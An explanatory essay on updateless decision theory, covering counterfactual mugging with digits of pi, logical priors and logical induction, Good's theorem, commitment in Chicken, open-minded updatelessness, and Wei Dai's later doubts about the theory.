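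The digit is 8, which an agent can find out by calculation, without observing anything. It then knows that the branch with the $10,000 is mathematically impossible, like a world in which 2 + 2 = 5. Uncertainty that computation alone would settle is called logical uncertainty. A logically updateless agent keeps choosing by the probabilities it had before the computation, so it pays.

### What Omega has to check

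When the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what the agent would have done had it been even. Omega can't do this by running the agent's program, because the program would calculate the digit and find that it is odd. If Omega did test agents this way, an agent could pass without ever having to pay when the digit is even, by following a policy of paying only when it is odd.

Omega could instead alter the program, replacing the result of its calculation with "even", and see whether the program then pays. This is easy if one step of the program calculates the digit and everything else depends on that step. It is much harder to say what Omega should alter to make an agent believe that 1 is even, since so much of what the agent knows depends on 1 being odd.

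Omega could also tell a simulated agent that the digit is even. But as a commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* pointed out, this works only if the agent takes Omega's word for it, since an agent that checks the digit will discover the lie.

### A program that knows more than its author

That post gives an argument for paying anyway. Suppose an AI system can't calculate the digit, but has to write a program that will have enough computing power to do so when it faces Omega. The AI system gets the program's winnings and bears its losses. Choosing whether the program should pay if asked is then the same as choosing whether to take a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If the AI system is willing to bet on digits of pi at all, it writes a program that pays. That program then has to hand over $100 even if it can calculate that the digit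 is even as easily as it can calculate 2 + 2.

The program shouldn't ignore the digit altogether, however. If someone offers it an ordinary even-money bet of $100 on the digit's parity, it should calculate the digit and win. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* reports on a 2013 meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The paper's goal is a decision theory that would use the calculation for the ordinary bet, but decide about Omega's request using a "logical prior" inherited from a creator who couldn't do the calculation.

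### Probabilities for impossible worlds

A logical prior is hard to define. Under the usual rules of probability, whatever follows from a certainty is itself certain. An agent that is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must therefore be certain that the 10,000th digit of pi is even, so assigning that a probability of 1/2 breaks these rules.

The workshop participants first tried to build theories by adding one axiom at a time, rejecting an addition only if it led to a contradiction with a short proof. An inconsistent theory could then survive and receive some probability if its contradictions all had long proofs. But the process can get stuck, because adding a statement and adding its negation may both lead to contradictions with short proofs. They next tried scoring each theory by how many tests of consistency it passes. This gave bad answers to questions about what would follow if something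 were true. For example, it implied both that arithmetic would be consistent and that it would be inconsistent.

The third attempt samples random proofs, including proofs in theories that may be false, such as arithmetic plus the claim that the billionth digit of pi is even. The agent considers programs it could run and estimates the value of each from the proofs about its consequences. Because the agent chooses a program instead of an act, it can calculate the digit when offered an ordinary bet and still pay Omega in the counterfactual mugging. But this works only with a suitable weighting of the theories, which someone still has to supply.

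*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) made the most important advance on the related problem of how to improve such probabilities. Its algorithm assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, including statements about the results of long computations and about its own probabilities, and refines them over time. It works like a market in which simple programs trade bets on mathematical statements, and the prices serve as probabilities. The prices come to reflect patterns in which statements are true, often long before anyone has a proof. An agent can use the algorithm to get reasonable probabilities for a digit it hasn't calculated, but the algorithm doesn't provide a fixed prior to return to after the calculation, or specify which of the agent's earlier probabilities to use when Omega asks for money.

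### When free information does harm

Soto describes the choice as a trade-off between learning and keeping one's strategic position. If an agent learns the digit and acts on it, it can answer a quiz question correctly, but it stops cooperating with the version of itself that would have found a different digit. An agent that knew exactly when the digit would be useful could calculate it for those occasions and ignore it otherwise. But an agent usually doesn't know this, and it faces the same choice about every other fact it might learn.

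For an agent on its own, there is normally no such trade-off. Good's theorem, the 1967 result behind the case for updating, says that free information never lowers expected utility. If o stands for what the agent might observe and a for its act, then

Σ P(o) · max over a of EU(a | o) ≥ max over a of Σ P(o) · EU(a | o)

The left side is the value of observing first and then choosing the best act, and the right side is the value of choosing one act without looking. The left side can't be smaller, because an agent that has looked can still choose the act it would have chosen without looking.

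In Chicken, a driver can do worse by seeing the other driver's choice if the other driver knows she will see it. As before, a driver gets 3 if both swerve, 5 if only the other swerves, 1 if only she swerves, and −10 in a crash. Suppose Bob goes straight with probability 2/13, as in the randomised equilibrium. If Alice can't see his choice, she averages 2.69. If she could see it and he still went straight with the same probability, she would do the opposite of what he did and average 11/13 × 5 + 2/13 × 1 = 4.38. But if Bob knows that she will see his choice and respond to it, he goes straight every time, and she gets 1.

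The theorem assumes that P(o), the chance of each observation, doesn't depend on whether the agent will have the information or how the agent will use it. Bob violates this assumption. The mugging violates a different one, because the payoff for one parity depends on what the agent would do given the other parity.

### A policy built on a mistake

The choices of an agent that ignores what it learns depend heavily on its initial beliefs. Suppose a driver plays Chicken once with each of thirty opponents, who can all predict her policy. She believes that each has a 10% chance of going straight whatever her policy, and that the rest will swerve if they foresee that she won't. Like the updateless driver in the earlier game of Chicken, she compares always going straight with giving way to committed opponents. Here the first policy is worth 3.5 a round and the second is worth 1, so she commits to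 going straight.

Suppose her belief is correct for the first ten rounds, but from round eleven on, half of her opponents go straight regardless. Her average payoff falls to 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 10 = −2.5 a round.

| Policy | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 11–30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go straight | 35 | −50 | −15 |
| Give way to committed opponents | 10 | 20 | 30 |

The commitment gains her 25 points in the first ten rounds and loses her 70 in the next twenty. A driver who decided case by case would lose nothing from the same mistaken belief, because she would swerve when she saw that an opponent was committed.

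If the prior had allowed for a change in the population, the best policy would have been to give way once crashes became frequent. Some errors are harder to avoid by improving the prior. Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) describes an agent whose prior gives some probability that it will end up in Lizard World, where the inhabitants richly reward anyone who would have refused to pay Omega on Earth. Like No-mega in the original mugging, the lizards can make refusal the better policy. If the agent gives Lizard World a prior probability of one in a million, a reward above about $5 billion is enough to do this.

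Becoming certain that it is on Earth doesn't help the agent, because the lizards reward what it does on Earth. Demski argues that an agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world it lives in, and that a broad prior will include many strange worlds like the lizards' world. An updateless agent may therefore keep giving up real gains for the sake of worlds it no longer believes in.

Demski also imagines that Omega returns every week and uses the same toss each time. It asks for $100 a week forever if the coin landed tails, and would have paid $10,000 a week if it had landed heads. After a hundred weeks, the agent has paid $10,000. Each week's payment looks as good under the prior as the first did, so an updateless agent never stops. Demski expects many people who would pay once to have doubts by then, especially if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin.

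### Learning by permission

Yudkowsky objects to the idea that an updateless agent refuses to learn or is afraid of information. In his view, learning just means reacting to new information as the agent's earlier self would have wanted. The agent can calculate the digit, win the quiz and still pay Omega. It should never need to stay ignorant, unless someone perversely punishes it for knowing the digit.

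Soto agrees that an updateless agent can learn in this sense. But the agent still has to use its prior to choose which of its acts may depend on which facts. Letting its acts depend on more facts helps it respond well to some opponents but lets others exploit it.

It doesn't help an agent to learn everything first and then decide what to use. If that decision depends on what the agent has learned, an opponent can predict and exploit it; otherwise, the agent has made the decision in advance. Yudkowsky's reply therefore answers the charge that updateless agents are ignorant, but the driver in the thirty-round example could follow his advice exactly and still crash, because her earlier self wanted her to keep going straight after every crash.

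### Thinking and looking

One proposed compromise is to update on the results of computations but not on observations. An agent that follows this rule pays Omega after a coin toss but refuses after calculating a digit of pi. It never has a reason to avoid thinking, so players in a commitment race could think as long as they liked before committing. A defender of this rule accepts that the agent loses money in the digit version, on the grounds that this version will probably be rare. An agent that expects to face it can bind itself before calculating the digit.

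But the boundary between computations and observations is not obvious. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that there is no sharp distinction between truths that depend only on meaning and truths that depend on how the world is. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* gives the example of an object locked in a safe whose combination is the answer to a mathematical problem. To an agent that can't solve the problem, not knowing what is in the safe feels just like not knowing the answer. Similarly, an agent can learn the same digit of pi by observation, reading it from a calculator's display, or by computation, working it out itself.

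A designer could settle this by defining whatever arrives through the program's input as an observation and whatever the program works out for itself as a computation. But the rule then fails in the kind of game where being updateless was supposed to help. If Alice simulates Bob and finds that he will go straight, she has learned this by computation, so under the rule she updates on it and swerves. Bob can exploit her just as he could if she had observed his choice and updated on it. Players who don't follow the rule would have an advantage over those who do, so even a player who likes the rule needs some reason to expect others to adopt it too.

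Demski considers a different compromise, in which the agent eventually updates on everything, but with a delay. For instance, it might always choose the policy that looks best given the beliefs it held at half its present age. Suppose Omega tosses a coin in week 10 and asks for $100 every week from then on. The agent pays for ten weeks. In week 20 it begins to use its beliefs from week 10, which include the result, and it stops paying. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, the agent always pays, because the beliefs it uses never include the latest toss.

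The delay limits how long an old mistake can do harm, but the agent is no longer dynamically consistent, because in week 1 it would want to bind itself to pay forever. Demski raises this objection himself, through an imaginary critic. He answers that an agent with a broad prior has good reason not to trust that prior so far. He then imagines people building an AI system that shares their values but doesn't know which of two priors is theirs. If acting on an even mixture of the two would lead to disaster, they would want the system to find out which prior was right and use that one. He thinks people are in the same position with respect to themselves, since they are still working out which prior they endorse. He doesn't claim that rationality requires eventual updating.

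### Possibilities nobody had thought of

The driver in the thirty-round example could have gone wrong by considering a change in the population and dismissing it, or by never thinking of it. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, address the second mistake, which they call a lack of awareness. They worry that early AI systems in a commitment race might bind themselves before thinking of everything that matters.

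Under this rule, an agent that becomes aware of a new possibility asks what prior it should have started with if it had been aware of everything it is aware of now. It then follows the best policy under that prior, among those consistent with its past actions. Unlike in ordinary updating, the agent still ignores evidence about which possibility is true, and corrects only the list of possibilities and their initial weights.

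If the driver realises after four bad rounds that the population might have changed, she can adopt the policy she should have started with and give way from then on. Her total is then 35 − 10 + 16 = 41, which is higher than the total for either policy in the table.

Macé and colleagues work through a single game of Chicken against a predictor. Alice gets 0 if she goes straight and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves, and −10 if they crash. At first she thinks all predictors will swerve if they foresee that she won't, so she plans to go straight whatever the predictor does. But then she sees him go straight and realizes that he might always do so. If she thinks she should have given this a probability of p at the start, going straight is worth −10p, so she swerves when p is above 1/10.

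An ordinary predictor can take advantage of this. He foresees that going straight will make Alice think of the other kind, so he goes straight, and she gets −1 where a more stubborn driver would have got 0. She could protect herself by refusing to reconsider whenever an opponent could profit from it, but she would then crash into everyone who really does always go straight. Macé and colleagues prove that no rule can always avoid both problems, and they prefer a rule that sometimes lets Alice be exploited. When a reader of *Open-minded updatelessness* objected that an agent gives up value by revoking a commitment, Macé and colleagues replied that it gives up none when judged by the prior it now thinks it should have had.

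Their rule doesn't tell an agent how to set that prior. One popular suggestion is to keep the relative probabilities of the old possibilities unchanged, but a new idea can be a reason to think one of them more likely than another. They also leave logical uncertainty for later work. An open-minded agent may still want to make itself closed-minded if others would then treat it better. Soto regards the rule as a way to look for relatively safe partial commitments, not as a way to avoid the trade-off.

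Philosophers also disagree about whether becoming aware of new possibilities requires a special rule. *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson, 2024) argues that orthodox Bayesian theory can already accommodate it. If so, an updateless agent would need an even clearer account of which changes in its beliefs its policy should ignore.

### Dai's doubts

By 2023, Dai was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he recalled that UDT had once seemed to solve several problems. He now thought it had mainly revealed new ones, including how to make logical updatelessness work and what to conclude from populations in which players who use causal decision theory do better.

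One of Dai's doubts concerns selfish values. Suppose a selfish woman is about to be copied, and the first copy will be able to give up $10 so that the second receives $100. Beforehand, she has an even chance of becoming either copy, so she wants the first to give up the $10, for an average gain of $45. Afterwards, the first copy cares only about herself and keeps the money. UDT avoids this conflict only because, as in the bomb case, it can't represent this kind of selfishness. People seem to have such values, and Dai doesn't know what they should do under the theory.

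In the comments, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy compared the conflict to the one Strotz described between the present and future selves of a person who discounts the future inconsistently. She thought rational copies should be able to resolve it by negotiating. This may be good advice for the woman before she is copied, but the copy who holds the $10 has nothing to gain from negotiating.

A related question is what an agent should believe when it doesn't know which of several observers it is, as with the absent-minded driver at an exit. UDT treats disagreements about this as differences in what agents care about. Suppose a coin toss creates nine copies of an agent on heads and one on tails, and each copy can accept a bet that wins $1 on heads and loses $3 on tails. If the agent cares about the copies' total winnings, accepting is worth ½ × 9 − ½ × 3 = $3. If it cares about their average winnings,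 accepting is worth ½ × 1 − ½ × 3 = −$1. UDT determines whether the agent should accept once it has one of these preferences, but Dai asks where the preference is supposed to come from.

He has the same question about the prior. In his exchange with Kosoy, he said he would find it unsatisfying if the choice of prior were subjective or arbitrary. Kosoy thinks that it is subjective and that no prior is best in every possible universe, because agents tend to do well in the universes to which their priors assign high probability.
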